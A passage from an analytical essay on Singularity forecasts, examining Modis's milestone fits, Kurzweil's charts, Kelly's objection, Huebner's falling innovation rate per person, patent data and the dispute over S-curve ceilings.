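Modis's exponential reaches infinity at a finite date, unlike an exponential in calendar time, because it grows by a constant factor of about 2.1 per milestone rather than per year. Since change is the inverse of the gap between milestones, each gap must be about 2.1 times shorter than the one before. In the fit used for the table of forecasts, the gaps after 1995 are 13.7, 6.5, 3.1, 1.5 and 0.7 years, and they keep shrinking at the same rate.

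Infinitely many such gaps have a finite total. If each is a fraction q of the one before, the sum is

first gap/(1 − q) = 13.7/(1 − 1/2.1), or about 26 years.

Counted from 1995, the series ends in about 2021. Modis has milestones arriving every six days by 2022 and infinite change within another year, but once milestones are six days apart, all the remaining ones fit into less than two weeks. The difference in end dates hardly matters, because he thought the uncertainty could easily be more than 20 years.

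The same sum can start at any milestone. If t is the date of a milestone and t* the end date, then

t* − t = ΔT/(1 − q) = 1.9 ΔT.

The gap that follows a milestone is thus always about 53 percent of the time left. Substituting this into ΔC = I/ΔT gives

ΔC = 1.9 I/(t* − t).

The change introduced at each milestone is inversely proportional to the time remaining until the date t*. Because the changes grow by a constant factor from one milestone to the next, their running total is a fixed multiple of the latest change. The total therefore follows x = C/(t* − t), the hyperbola that von Foerster fitted to world population.

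Modis's exponential, which is a hyperbola when plotted against time, reaches infinity more than twenty years before 2045, when Kurzweil expected the Singularity. Kurzweil calculated that date from the price of computing, and his formula for computing power stays finite at every date. If no milestone occurred in 2009 or 2015, that would be evidence against Modis's curve but not against Kurzweil's date.

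### Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity"

Kurzweil presented the milestone data in several charts near the beginning of *The Singularity Is Near*. One of them, "Countdown to Singularity", shows each event's age on the horizontal axis and the time until the next event on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. The events fall close to a straight diagonal line from the remote past to the twentieth century. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) took such charts to show that technological evolution grew smoothly out of the biological evolution that had produced a technology-making species.

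Another of Kurzweil's charts combined fifteen sources that he presented as independent. According to Modis, fourteen of these were lists from Modis's own articles. The fifteenth was the average of thirteen of the others. It came from *The Limits of Complexity and Change*, a shorter article Modis published in *The Futurist* in 2003. By his count, only twelve of the fifteen were independent. He also complained that Kurzweil had not checked the data or estimated the uncertainties, which he said any serious scientist would have done with evidence for a central thesis. The complaint is fair, though most of the faults were in lists that Modis had chosen and published.

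Modis and Kurzweil accepted the same record of milestones up to 2000. Those milestones fit both an exponential and a logistic curve fairly well, so their disagreement about the future came from what each already believed about limits to growth.

Kevin Drum, who reviewed Kurzweil's book for Washington Monthly, noticed that its "Countdown to Singularity" chart stopped about thirty years before publication. He extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then be arriving about a week apart. On that line, the time between one event and the next is proportional to how long ago the event happened, so an event a few weeks old should be followed by another within days or weeks.

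Kurzweil answered by email that nobody can validly extend a line on such a chart, because a logarithmic axis of time before the present cannot continue into the future. He wrote that a forecaster must put time on an ordinary axis and also show that the technology will not run into a limit. The log-log chart shows only that change accelerated in the past. He was right about the mathematics, but he had titled the chart "Countdown to Singularity", which encouraged readers to make the extrapolation he now ruled out.

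### Kelly's objection

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, generalized Drum's point in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his site The Technium. He argued that any chart of this kind shows a singularity at time zero, the day someone draws it. If Benjamin Franklin had made the chart in 1800, it would have shown a singularity in 1800. A chart made at the time of the first cities, or in the year 3006, would also show one at its own date. Kelly concluded that the singularity is an illusion that moves with the observer.

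His argument works against the chart but not against every analysis of the gaps, because the gap between two events is the same whenever someone measures it. If Franklin had owned Modis's list up to 1800, its last complete gap would have been the 316 years from the Renaissance cluster, at about 1461, to the steam engine cluster, at about 1777. If each later gap had been 2.1 times shorter than the one before, the next would have lasted about 150 years and all the later gaps together about 285. This rough calculation gives a singular date near 2060, more than two and a half centuries after Franklin drew his chart.

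But the calculation uses a list from 2002, and Franklin would have written his own. He might well have included several events of the 1780s and 1790s that nobody now remembers as turning points, and the shorter gaps between events at the end of his list would have moved the singular date closer to his own time. The strength of Kelly's objection therefore depends on how much each generation overrates its own events. A good test would be to fit lists compiled in earlier centuries and see whether later lists give later singular dates.

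Kurzweil also denied that "singularity" refers to infinity. He compared it to the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which an outsider can hardly see, although nothing is infinite there. He agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but argued that it can still reach a level that transforms the world. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, doubled from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 and then 40,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the same doublings started from 10 million nodes and had profound consequences. The example counters Kelly's claim that no point on the curve can be special. It does not support the milestone chart, because the number of nodes is a quantity with real units, and nobody can say how many milestones a year would transform society.

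Kelly reposted the essay twenty years later, and a reader objected that a system can reorganise itself abruptly even when the underlying trend is smooth. Kelly agreed and admitted that he had confused the old idea of the singularity, a sudden phase change, with the intelligence explosion that was supposed to cause it. He said such a change could come any day now. He thus kept his objection to inferring the Singularity from a curve but accepted that it did not rule out a sudden transformation.

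### Fading memory and the choice of events

Modis raised a more radical doubt about his own data in an afterthought to his 2012 paper. He suggested that there might have been no acceleration at all and that the crowding of recent milestones might be only a matter of perception. Somebody had told him that he should have included Facebook because it was just as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would know what either was. He thought the pattern could be explained entirely by people remembering recent events better.

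A bias toward recent events would in principle produce Kurzweil's diagonal even if nothing had sped up. Suppose that important events have always happened at a constant rate, but that an event's chance of making the list falls in proportion to its age. An event twice as old is half as likely to be listed, but a period that starts and ends twice as long ago is twice as long and contains twice as many events. The list will therefore contain as many events from 50 to 100 years ago as from 5 to 10 billion years ago. The gaps between listed events will shrink in proportion to their age, so the points will form the diagonal.

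Bias seems unlikely to explain all of the apparent acceleration. If events as important as the transistor had always come every 50 years or so, there would have been about 80 million of them since life began, nearly all now forgotten. That seems incredible for a planet that had only microbes for most of that time. Bias could explain much more of the acceleration over the last few thousand years, where it would require perhaps a hundred forgotten inventions. It could also easily add or remove a milestone near the present, which is enough to change the forecasts.

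The way Modis grouped his data made the acceleration look smoother than it was. In his original paper he also examined the record more closely and drew seven smaller S-curves through it by eye, with long level stretches between them. In one level stretch, from about 800 million to 20 million years ago, he counted eleven major events, including the Cambrian explosion, the first insects, the first reptiles and the death of the dinosaurs, which he judged to be roughly evenly spaced. In the canonical list, however, the gaps over much of the same period shrink from 220 million years to less than 30 million. He had grouped events into time buckets that narrow towards the present, so a single early bucket contained the first invertebrates, land plants, insects, amphibians and reptiles, while later events got buckets of their own.

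The width of the buckets also largely determined the growth rate. Between the Big Bang and the milestone of 1950, the ages in the canonical list fall by an average factor of 2.12 per step, and the fitted exponential grows by almost exactly the same factor. Buckets twice as wide on the logarithmic scale would have given about half as many milestones, each bringing about four and a half times as much change as the last.

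Modis's list hides a slowdown early in history because it puts quarks, protons, neutrons and atoms into one milestone with the Big Bang. Cosmologists date protons to the first second and atoms to about 400,000 years later. A list that counted these steps separately would show events close together at the beginning, then increasingly far apart for billions of years before they became more frequent again.

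The fits also raise the suspicion that the list of milestones favors recent events. The exponential fit puts the end of history in about 2021, and the logistic fit puts its turning point around 1990, so both place the most exceptional moment in some 15 billion years within about two decades of the paper's publication. Modis noted how remarkable this was, writing that "we happen to be positioned at the world's prime", the only time when an 80-year life can include three milestones. He could be right, but an author in any century would get the same impression from a list that has fewer events the further back it goes.

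Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, defended the list against the complaint that it mixes galaxies with inventions. He wrote that the fitted curves would change imperceptibly if he dropped the first two milestones and began with the formation of the Earth. Dropping everything before humans would make no significant difference either, he argued, because the points follow a plain exponential until after the fall of Rome. This shows that the forecasts hardly depend on cosmology, but it also implies that they depend almost entirely on the last few milestones, where the other lists help least.

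The population estimates that von Foerster used are better evidence of acceleration in the human era than the milestones are. They show growth speeding up over most of the last two thousand years, and they don't depend on judgments about which events were important.

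## Huebner's falling innovation rate, 2005

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), Jonathan Huebner concluded that innovation per person had peaked in 1873 and that humanity had already developed about 85 percent of the technology that would ever be worth developing. He used more than 7,000 events, so no single entry could change his result much, whereas Modis's forecast of a slowdown depended on whether one or two recent inventions belonged on a list of 28.

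Huebner worked on navigation at the US Naval Air Warfare Center in China Lake, California, but did this study on his own, without funding. In the New Scientist article *Entering a dark age of innovation*, Adler (2005) collected Huebner's explanations and the reactions of several futurists. Huebner told Adler that promised advances had long seemed to arrive late, and that he had begun to wonder whether there was a limit to what technology could achieve.

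### Events per billion people

Huebner took his events from *The History of Science and Technology* (2004), a chronology by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans with 8,583 entries. He kept the 7,198 that date from after the Dark Ages, which he treated as ending in 1453. He counted the events in each year and divided by world population to get what he called the rate of innovation, which he took to measure how much the average person contributes to new technology.

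Huebner accepted that the compilers' choice of events was subjective, but argued that a list is still useful if its compilers apply the same standards throughout. He compared it to measuring economic output from a list of important products whose prices nobody knows. The weakness of this method is that it gives every event the same weight, whereas economists use prices to account for differences in value. Bunch and Hellemans, for example, give 37 entries to space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. Huebner mentioned the shuttle flights himself, but thought that minor improvements made up a larger share of the recent entries, so removing them would make the decline steeper.

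Event lists usually favour recent times, which would tend to hide a decline, so a falling rate is more convincing than a rising one would be. But historians need time to recognise which inventions matter, so a book published in 2004 may list too few from the 1980s and 1990s.

The innovation rate per person rose unevenly from the fifteenth century, with a high point in the second half of the seventeenth, when Newton developed calculus. It peaked in the decade around 1845 and fell through most of the twentieth century, despite better education and the invention of the computer. Huebner noticed that it tended to drop during major wars, including both world wars.

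### The fitted curve

Huebner began with an imaginary world with a constant population and a limit to technology. Innovation in this world rises and falls much as in the logistic life cycle, peaking halfway to the limit. He modeled this rise and fall with a Gaussian, the bell curve of the normal distribution.

Since the real population was growing, he assumed that more people make the bell taller and narrower. This gave him the formula

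r = k₁P^k₂ × exp(−k₃[P^k₂(t − μ)]²),

where r is the number of events per year per billion people, P the world population in billions, t the year, and μ (mu) the year in which the rate would peak if population were constant. Fitting the formula to the yearly data from 1453 to 2003 gave k₁ = 15.11, k₂ = 0.3078, k₃ = 0.00001732 and μ = 1832. Population growth moves the peak from 1832 to 1873.

For 1980, with 4.45 billion people, P^k₂ is 1.58. Multiplying this by the 148 years since 1832 gives about 234. Squaring that and multiplying by k₃ gives 0.95. The exponential of −0.95 is 0.386, so r = 15.11 × 1.58 × 0.386, or about 9.2 events per billion people. Multiplying by the population gives 41 events worldwide. The table repeats the calculation for other years.

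| Year | World population (billions) | Events per year per billion people | Events per year in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 1.40 | 16.2 | 23 |
| 1900 | 1.63 | 15.8 | 26 |
| 1950 | 2.56 | 13.1 | 34 |
| 1980 | 4.45 | 9.2 | 41 |
| 2000 | 6.08 | 6.0 | 36 |
| 2024 | 8.2 | 2.8 | 23 |

The innovation rate per person falls by 63 percent between 1873 and 2000. The total rate keeps rising until about 1980, and in 2000 it is still 60 percent higher than in 1873.

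The peak year is much less certain than it looks, because the fitted curve stays within 3 percent of its highest value from 1850 to 1900. Small changes in the data or the population estimates could move the peak by decades.

Huebner told Adler that the world would reach the "dark ages point" in 2024, when the innovation rate per person would return to its Dark Ages level of about three events per billion people. He added that he was not predicting another dark age, since a much larger population would still produce many more innovations than medieval people had. His formula gives as many events for 2024 as for 1873, which fell in the middle of what he called the golden age of innovation.

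### Why the choice of denominator decides the result

For a forecast of the Singularity, the world's total rate of invention matters more than the rate per person. If inventions spread to everyone, as in Kremer's model, the speed at which technology changes people's lives depends on the total. By that measure, the fitted curve shows innovation speeding up for a century after 1873.

It also brings Huebner much closer to Modis, who put the peak rate of change at about 1990. But Modis told Adler that there was as much change ahead as behind, whereas on Huebner's curve about three-quarters of all events, past and future, had happened by 1980. The fall in the total after 1980 is weak evidence of a decline, though, because it is small and a bell curve has to turn down eventually.

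The rate per person instead measures whether people become more inventive as technology accumulates. Huebner argued that without a limit they should, because they have more technology to build on. Kurzweil relies on the same feedback, and a real decline per person would be evidence against it. But world population is a poor measure of how many people are in a position to invent. In *Discussion of Huebner Article*, Modis (2005) replied that innovators were a shrinking percentage of the world's people. Huebner had acknowledged that much of humanity lived in poor, fast-growing countries that contributed little to technology.

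The size of the decline depends on which population is used, as a rough calculation shows. The richer countries had about 0.8 billion people in 1950 and 1.2 billion in 2000. If they had produced all the events on the fitted curve, the rate per billion of their people would have fallen from 42 to 30, or by a little over a quarter. The rate per head of world population falls by more than half.

Huebner thought dividing by population was cautious, because other denominators would make the decline steeper. World income per person grew by a factor of 9.62 in the twentieth century, while population grew by a factor of 3.77, so dividing by income per person instead makes the fall 2.55 times as large. But income per person is largely a result of technology, so dividing by it treats the wealth that innovations create as evidence that innovation is declining.

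Spending on education is a more sensible choice because it is closer to what goes into innovation. American spending per person, after inflation, grew about sixfold between 1949–50 and 2001–02, while the population did not quite double. Huebner had no comparable figures for the whole world, but he thought this measure would probably show a steeper decline too. He may well have been right, and economists later compared research effort with its results much more carefully. Such comparisons show how much money or effort progress takes, but progress can take more of both and still speed up if people put enough into it.

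### A limit built into the curve

The area under a bell curve is finite, so fitting one to yearly innovations always implies a limit on the total number of innovations. The data determine only the size of that limit and when the peak comes.

Huebner multiplied r by P to get the total number of events per year, then added up the totals over all time, past and future. He called the sum the economic limit of technology, meaning a limit on what is worth doing, which people would reach before any limit set by physics. His example was a canal across the United States from the Pacific to the Atlantic, which engineers could dig but nobody could afford. He defined the level of technology as the percentage of all these events that had already happened. He put it at 85 percent in 2004 and projected 90 percent in 2018 and 95 percent in 2038.

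The percentages seem less plausible when converted to numbers of events. If some 7,200 events make up most of the first 85 percent, then only about 1,300 more technological events will ever happen, or about 35 times the 37 entries for the space shuttle missions.

The formula is also an odd description of a limit. If population is constant, the area under the curve for events per person is

k₁√(π/k₃), or about 6,400 events per billion people.

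P no longer appears in this expression, so a world with a steady population of one billion would produce about 6,400 events in its whole history, and a world of two billion would produce twice as many. But if the number of worthwhile technologies were fixed, a larger population would only find them sooner.

Huebner claimed that the limited model fitted the data better than an unlimited one, but he gave no measure of how well either fitted. His unlimited model was an exponential in which technology grows by 0.7 percent a year. He fitted it to the limited curve for the years 1453 to 1873, not to the events themselves. The two models give nearly the same values for the whole period that his data cover. With his constants, the exponential is at 90 percent of the supposed limit in 2004, compared with 85 percent on the limited curve, and it passes 100 percent only in 2019.

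The fall in the rate per person does not clearly distinguish the limited curve from the unlimited one either. Huebner expected this rate to rise exponentially in a world without limits. But on his unlimited curve, the number of events per year only doubles over the twentieth century, while the population grew by a factor of 3.77, so the rate per person falls by 47 percent even without a limit. On the limited curve it falls by 62 percent. Evidence for a limit would have to come from the difference between those two declines, and Huebner did not test whether the data were good enough to show it.

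Huebner also left out the possibility that progress keeps getting harder but never stops, as in the general growth law with φ below 1. Technology would then still pass any given level eventually. If the population were also growing fast, the record could easily look like Huebner's.

Nobody can check Huebner's forecast that technology would reach 90 percent of its limit in 2018, because the limit exists only as a property of the fitted curve. In principle, historians could test his predicted fall in yearly totals, from 36 events in 2000 to 23 in 2024, against a new chronology of those years compiled to Bunch and Hellemans's standards.

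### A limit of technology or of the brain

Huebner described technology to Adler as a tree whose trunk and main branches are fields such as transport and energy. In his view, people had discovered most of the major branches and were now filling in twigs and leaves. He offered this only as a feeling, and it would be hard to test, because an engineer in 1873 could hardly have named computing or genetic engineering as a missing branch.

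Huebner also considered a different explanation, that innovation was reaching the limits of the human brain. He argued that people already receive far more information than they can process, so giving them more will not make them more inventive. He suggested that some inventions might raise the innovation rate again: technology that filters and ranks information, ways to increase the brain's capacity, artificial intelligence, or a highly intelligent genetically engineered organism.

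These two explanations have almost opposite implications for the Singularity. If few worthwhile technologies remain, even a superhuman machine will soon run out of things to invent, but if the brain is the bottleneck, such a machine would remove it. Huebner's list of remedies overlaps with the routes to superhuman intelligence that Vinge described in 1993. Huebner did not choose between the explanations, and his data could not distinguish them, because both lead to the same fall in events per person. Although he is usually counted among the critics of the Singularity, the decline he reported gives little reason to doubt Good's argument about machines that design better machines if the second explanation is right.

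### Patents per American

Huebner checked his result against US patents from 1790 onwards. He divided the patents issued each year to US residents by the country's population. The patent office counts patents exactly, and a series for one rich country avoids the problem of poor countries with fast-growing populations. The rate peaked in 1916, 43 years after the peak in events, then declined, with a noticeable recovery in the 1990s. Huebner thought the series looked more like a bell curve than like exponential growth, and took it as further evidence of a limit.

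Bailey (2005) reports in *Creative Accounting*, an article in Reason magazine, that the innovation rate had fallen to half its peak by 1985 but was back at 75 percent by 1999. Huebner's chart made this recovery look smaller because it showed ten-year averages and ended with the average for the 1990s.

John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, a think tank devoted to accelerating change, returned to the patent office's data when he reviewed Huebner's paper. He found that patents per person had recovered to 95 percent of their peak and wondered why Huebner had not used more recent figures. A reader quoted this passage in *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation*, a MetaFilter discussion started by stbalbach (2005). Patents per person had risen from half their peak to nearly all of it within about twenty years, which is hard to reconcile with the falling side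 of a bell curve.

A study by the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, reported in Computerworld, counted 410 patents per million people in 1916 and about 387 in 2011, or 94 percent of the 1916 record. Only 1916, 1915, 1885 and 1932 had higher rates than 2010 and 2011. Americans received considerably more patents in the following years, and the rate passed its 1916 peak during the 2010s. The patent series therefore no longer has the shape that supported Huebner's argument.

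Patents measure how often inventors seek and obtain one kind of legal protection, so the halving and later recovery of American patenting do not show that inventiveness followed the same course. According to Historical Statistics of the United States, a standard reference work, the decline in the twentieth century probably reflects the rise of corporate research laboratories and of substitutes for patents, rather than a slower pace of innovation. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* points out that patent law also changed a great deal over the period. These reasons for discounting the fall apply equally to the recovery.

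A patent series for US residents also covers less of the world's invention than it once did. In an article for SSTI, an American organisation that follows innovation policy, Gowder reports that foreign entities own more than half of all US utility patents, the type that protects inventions. Progress could therefore be fast even while patents per American were falling.

### What the futurists replied

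Kurzweil told Adler that the list of events was arbitrary and had "no basis as a measure of innovation". The objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to the lists behind Kurzweil's own milestone charts.

Eric Drexler, who developed some of the main ideas of nanotechnology, more usefully proposed measuring what technology can do, such as the speed of transport, the capacity of data channels and the cost of computation. He said some of these had grown exponentially and some had not. These measures don't depend on what a historian finds memorable, but they don't give a single answer for technology as a whole, because someone still has to decide how to weigh faster computers against aeroplanes that are no faster than before.

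Drexler also expected nanotechnology to break through Huebner's limit by letting people manufacture goods atom by atom on a desktop. No such machine exists as of 2026. This doesn't refute him, because he had said it would take many years of research, but the example doesn't support his side so far.

Smart accepted Huebner's findings but thought that innovation was moving from people to machines. A great deal of computation goes into designing a modern car, running its supply chain and automating its production, and Smart argued that nobody notices these steps as innovations any more. Bailey reports a similar argument, that the Model T and the Toyota Prius are both cars but have very different technologies under their hoods.

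Huebner answered that it made no difference whether people or machines were the source of an innovation, and that one historians of technology had not noticed was probably minor. This defense of the list relies on its compilers' judgment, which Smart had questioned. A thousand small improvements to engines, none of them worth an entry, could together matter more than one famous invention. Smart, however, could explain away any decline by appealing to invisible progress. Drexler's approach offers a way to test for such progress, since hidden improvements in cars should show up in fuel consumption, reliability or road deaths.

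Smart's review, as quoted by stbalbach, also suggested that human innovation might level off as incomes rise, just as population growth does, because people turn to other interests once technology has met their needs. A falling rate of innovation per person would then be a sign of satisfaction. This idea is hard to reconcile with the growth in education spending that Huebner reported, though that spending may have had many purposes besides invention.

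### Other lists of events

The Adam Smith Institute describes a 2012 study in which the psychologist Michael Woodley compared Huebner's series with others. Woodley found a correlation of 0.865 with figures from Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*. Murray measured contributions to science and the arts partly by how much space reference works gave to particular people. The correlation was 0.853 with an index that another researcher, Gary, calculated in 1993 from Isaac Asimov's chronology of science. Woodley also divided Bunch and Hellemans's events by the population of developed countries alone, and the resulting series also correlated with Huebner's.

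Correlations this high show that the decline is not peculiar to one book. But the sources are less independent than they look, because historians and encyclopaedists read each other. Any two series divided by the same population figures will also tend to move together. Murray's inventory stops at 1950, before most of the fall on Huebner's curve.

The lists also show different trends in the total number of events per year. Gary's index fell about fivefold per person in a hundred years while world population grew almost fourfold, so the total must have fallen by roughly a quarter. On Huebner's curve, it rose by about 40 percent during the twentieth century.

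Woodley's own explanation for the decline was a fall in the "genotypic IQ" of Western populations, according to *The social and scientific temporal correlates of genotypic intelligence and the Flynn effect*, Kaplinski's (2013) slides about the study. Genotypic IQ here means the intelligence people would show in the best possible environment. A correlation between two long trends is very weak evidence for this explanation, because many other things changed over the same centuries, including the size and location of the population in the denominator.

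A much larger count suggests the opposite trend. Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, used a language model to search English Wikipedia for articles about technological innovations. They found 54,079 innovations from prehistory to 1999 and recorded when and where each first worked. In their data, innovations per person worldwide rose greatly over the very long run. The American rate climbed steadily for more than two centuries, including the decades when patents per American were falling.

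The European record supports Huebner more. Britain's innovation rate was extraordinarily high during and after the first Industrial Revolution but has stagnated since, and rates in Germany and France fell after the Second World War. Yet these countries kept getting richer. Buera and colleagues explain this by the spread of technology across borders, and point to post-war Japan, which grew very fast with few innovations of its own. Their finding is another reason not to treat a country's innovations per person as a measure of how fast its technology is advancing.

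The two counts use different units. Buera and colleagues told the model to discard particular versions of a product unless they were significant advances themselves, so the list includes the iPhone but not the iPhone 13. They also excluded historical events. Under these rules, 37 shuttle missions would not have separate entries. Huebner expected removing such entries to make the decline steeper, but the American series rises without them.

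Wikipedia probably favours recent technology, because all its editors live in this century. Buera and colleagues checked their counts against patent applications and found that the same countries were most innovative by both measures between 1970 and 1999. That check does not test whether Wikipedia covers the 1870s as fully as the 1970s. The rate per person in 1873 on Huebner's curve is 2.7 times the rate in 2000, so a source that covered the later year 2.7 times as thoroughly would show no decline.

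## The dispute over S-curves, 2005 to 2012

Modis also argued, without relying on a list of events, that every exponential trend in nature is the early part of an S-curve, and that by the time a trend matters to society, its ceiling is close. He used this argument against Kurzweil's book in 2006, and in 2012 he added that such a trend can grow to at most about 14 times its present level. If he is right, no technology that already matters to society can produce a Singularity by 2045.

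### The gap between an exponential and its S-curve

Kurzweil printed a correlation coefficient beside his exponential fits as a sign of their quality. Modis replied that the coefficient measures only how consistently two series rise together, not how closely a curve fits the data. A steep line and an almost flat one can correlate perfectly. He also doubted Kurzweil's double exponential, which appeared only in charts that divided by price, such as calculations per second per $1,000. Modis saw that measure as a ratio of two S-curves, one for processor performance and one for cost, and such a ratio can easily grow more slowly than a plain exponential.

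To estimate where a trend stands on its S-curve, Modis compared the curve with the exponential that it follows at the start. If p is the penetration, the exponential is higher than the S-curve by

p/(1 − p)

of the S-curve's own value. At 13 percent penetration the gap is 0.13/0.87, or 15 percent, and Modis expected most readers to agree that nobody could confuse the two curves any longer. He described these gaps as fractions of the ceiling, which is a slip. Measured against the ceiling, the gap at 13 percent penetration is only 2 percent.

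| Penetration | Exponential above S-curve by | Ceiling as a multiple of the present level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 1% | 100 |
| 7% | 7.5% | 14 |
| 10% | 11% | 10 |
| 13% | 15% | 7.7 |
| 20% | 25% | 5 |
| 50% | 100% | 2 |

The two curves are harder to separate in practice than the table suggests, because forecasters adjust their exponential to fit the data. Modis, for example, plotted cumulative US oil production from 1859 and found that an exponential fitted about as well as an S-curve until 1951, when the S-curve had reached about 20 percent of its ceiling.

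The 13 percent rule sets only a minimum on future growth. A trend that still looks exponential has at least a sevenfold increase ahead of it, but the rule also allows a millionfold increase. Modis needed a separate argument to set a maximum.

### Seedlings and the factor of 14

Modis took the maximum from infant mortality in nature. Rabbits may eat a seedling that has reached less than a tenth of the tree's final height. Similarly, he argued, a growth process below 10 percent of its ceiling "cannot possibly have a serious impact on society". In his 2011 synopsis, *There Will Be No Singularity*, he combined this with the 13 percent rule to argue that any trend that seems to be approaching Kurzweil's "knee" must have completed between 10 and 13 percent of its growth, so it can still grow by a factor of 7 to 10.

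The 2012 chapter supports the limit with three processes, which widen the range to 7–13 percent and raise the largest factor to 14. Modis had used the same three processes in 2006 but got different results.

| Process | Penetration at the "knee", 2006 | Penetration at the "knee", 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 8% or 28% | 8% |
| US oil, cumulative production | 10% | 7% |
| Transistors per Intel processor | 3% | 12.5% |

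The figures depend on a judgment about when each process became important. World population was at 28 percent of its ceiling if the explosion began around 1950, but at 8 percent if it began in the seventeenth century. Modis placed the knee for oil in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced nearly all horses in personal transport. In 2006 his cases gave a remaining factor of about 30, which he rounded up to 100 to be safe, and the later, much tighter limit did not come from better data.

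The figure for transistors cannot support the rule, because Modis took its ceiling from Gordon Moore rather than from the data. Moore, the co-founder of Intel, is known for the "law" that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He expected five more doublings in the quotation that Modis used in 2006, and three in the one he used in 2012. Five doublings multiply the count by 32, so the current count would be 3 percent of the ceiling. Three multiply it by 8, so it would be 12.5 percent.

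### Why the rule fails

Modis's conclusion depends on the premise that nothing below 10 percent of its ceiling can matter, but his own chip curve contradicts that premise. If processors were at 12.5 percent of their ceiling in 2012 and had been doubling every two years, they were at about 0.2 percent in 2000. By then the personal computer had changed office work and the Internet boom was at its height. An observer who applied the rule in 2000 would have concluded that at most a fourteenfold increase remained, when the curve still had a 500-fold increase ahead.

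The seedling comparison is also misleading. Rabbits threaten a seedling because of its absolute size, not the fraction of its final height it has reached. A redwood at a tenth of its final height is about ten metres tall, and rabbits are no threat to it. Likewise, a technology's effect on society depends on what it can do now, which is little evidence of how much it could improve.

World population gives another reason for caution. Modis found a nearly perfect S-curve in data from 1900 to 2009, and in 2006 he had put its ceiling at 9 billion. In data from the year 0 to 2000, taken in fifty-year steps, he found an S-curve that ends at 1.75 trillion people around the year 2700. He described this second curve as 23 percent complete, which cannot be right, because the 2000 population of 6 billion is about 0.3 percent of 1.75 trillion. If the larger ceiling were real, the population explosion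 would have had its effects when population was well under 1 percent of it. Modis admitted that a ceiling estimated from so early a stage is very uncertain, by up to 75 percent either way according to a simulation he had published with Alain Debecker. But his two ceilings, estimated from different periods, differ by a factor of nearly 200.

The speed of the world's fastest supercomputers provides a direct test of the knee argument. Modis applied the argument to them in 2006, but assumed that their exponential growth would continue until 2045, followed by a final factor of 100. The 2011 version starts from that year and limits further growth to a factor of 7 to 10. In November 2011 the fastest machine, Japan's K computer, performed about 10.5 quadrillion calculations per second. In November 2024 the fastest was El Capitan in California, at 1,742 quadrillion, more than 160 times as many.

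This shows that one cannot find a trend's ceiling by asking whether the trend already matters, but it does not refute the claim that all exponentials end.

### New technologies for old

Kurzweil agreed that technologies saturate. In *Ray Kurzweil on Modis' "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen"* (2012), a reply printed with the chapter, he complained that Modis had borrowed this idea from Kurzweil's book and used it against a claim the book never made. In Kurzweil's account, each method of computing follows an S-curve, and when its potential runs out, another takes over. In the 1950s engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could get no smaller, then moved to transistors and later to integrated circuits. He counted at least four such changes and expected three-dimensional chips to bring the next.

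His law therefore covers only what he calls basic measures of information technology, above all calculations per second per constant dollar. It does not cover GDP, AIDS cases or nuclear power. It also excludes the number of Internet users, because the number of people doing anything must level off, and the number of transistors on a chip, because that applies only to a single method of computing.

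This answers most of Modis's examples, but it also makes the law harder to test. Modis drew his GDP chart to compare with one in Kurzweil's book, which also had a chart of the Internet's spread. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* lists other exponentials in the book, including Internet hosts, nanotechnology citations and processor clock speed, and suggests that Kurzweil picked the cases that suited him. Clock speed stalled around the time the book appeared. Intel sold a 3.8 gigahertz desktop processor in late 2004, and twenty years later the fastest reached only about 6 gigahertz. If a measure counts as basic only until it saturates, no slowdown can contradict the law. Calculations per dollar are a fairer test, because Kurzweil had committed himself to that measure by 2001.

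Modis's oil curve illustrates Kurzweil's point. Modis's two readings, 7 percent in the early 1930s and 20 percent in 1951, imply an S-curve with its midpoint in the early 1970s. Yearly production should then have peaked around that time and fallen to about 15 percent of the peak by 2024. It did peak in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day, and by 2008 it had fallen to 5 million. Then producers learned to extract oil from shale by hydraulic fracturing, and in 2024 the United States pumped a record 13.2 million barrels a day. The S-curve described only what the earlier methods could extract, so it did not predict this increase.

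Kurzweil expected the whole series of S-curves to end at physical limits. From the matter and energy needed to process a bit of information, he calculated that computing per dollar could still improve by a factor of trillions, about as much as it had improved since the first computers. Modis thought that computing power would fall short of Kurzweil's most distant forecasts by at least 25 powers of ten, mostly because nobody would want so much. He argued that people no longer ask for faster cars or thinner pocket calculators. But extra computing power can go to a different problem, whereas a driver can use only one car at a time.

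Kurzweil's calculation rebuts the claim that a ceiling must be near, because it estimates the ceiling independently of the trend. It doesn't show that anyone will reach that ceiling. Engineers would have to keep finding new methods that someone is willing to pay for, and progress could stop far below what physics allows.

### Nested S-curves

Modis agreed that technologies succeed one another, each with its own S-curve, but argued that these small curves add up to a larger S-curve with its own ceiling. His examples were the stable elements, which chemists discovered in four bursts over three centuries, and Italy's railways, which were built in three waves. Each series as a whole followed an S-curve and came to an end.

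The examples are sound but not typical, because the number of stable elements and the number of places in Italy that need a railway are both limited. Applying the idea to computing requires knowing the ceiling of the larger curve, which raises the original question on a bigger scale.

Modis believed he could estimate how far a large curve had progressed from the length of the small curves within it. In his model, the small curves are short at the beginning of the large curve, longest around its midpoint and short again near its end. A worker who loads computers onto trucks and notices that the names on the boxes change three times as often as before could infer that the technology is about 87 percent exhausted. Modis applied the model to Microsoft's Windows. Windows XP had lasted longest before its successor appeared, Vista had lasted 57 percent as long, and Windows 7 seemed likely to last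 53 percent as long. He concluded that Windows was between 69 and 80 percent exhausted and would stop growing by the late 2020s.

The next releases did not fit the pattern. Microsoft released Windows 10 in July 2015 and Windows 11 in October 2021, a gap of more than six years, compared with a little over five after XP. Modis's method places the midpoint at the longest gap, which is now about fourteen years later. Microsoft had meanwhile begun to release large updates under the same name, which suggests that the gaps reflect marketing at least as much as technical growth.

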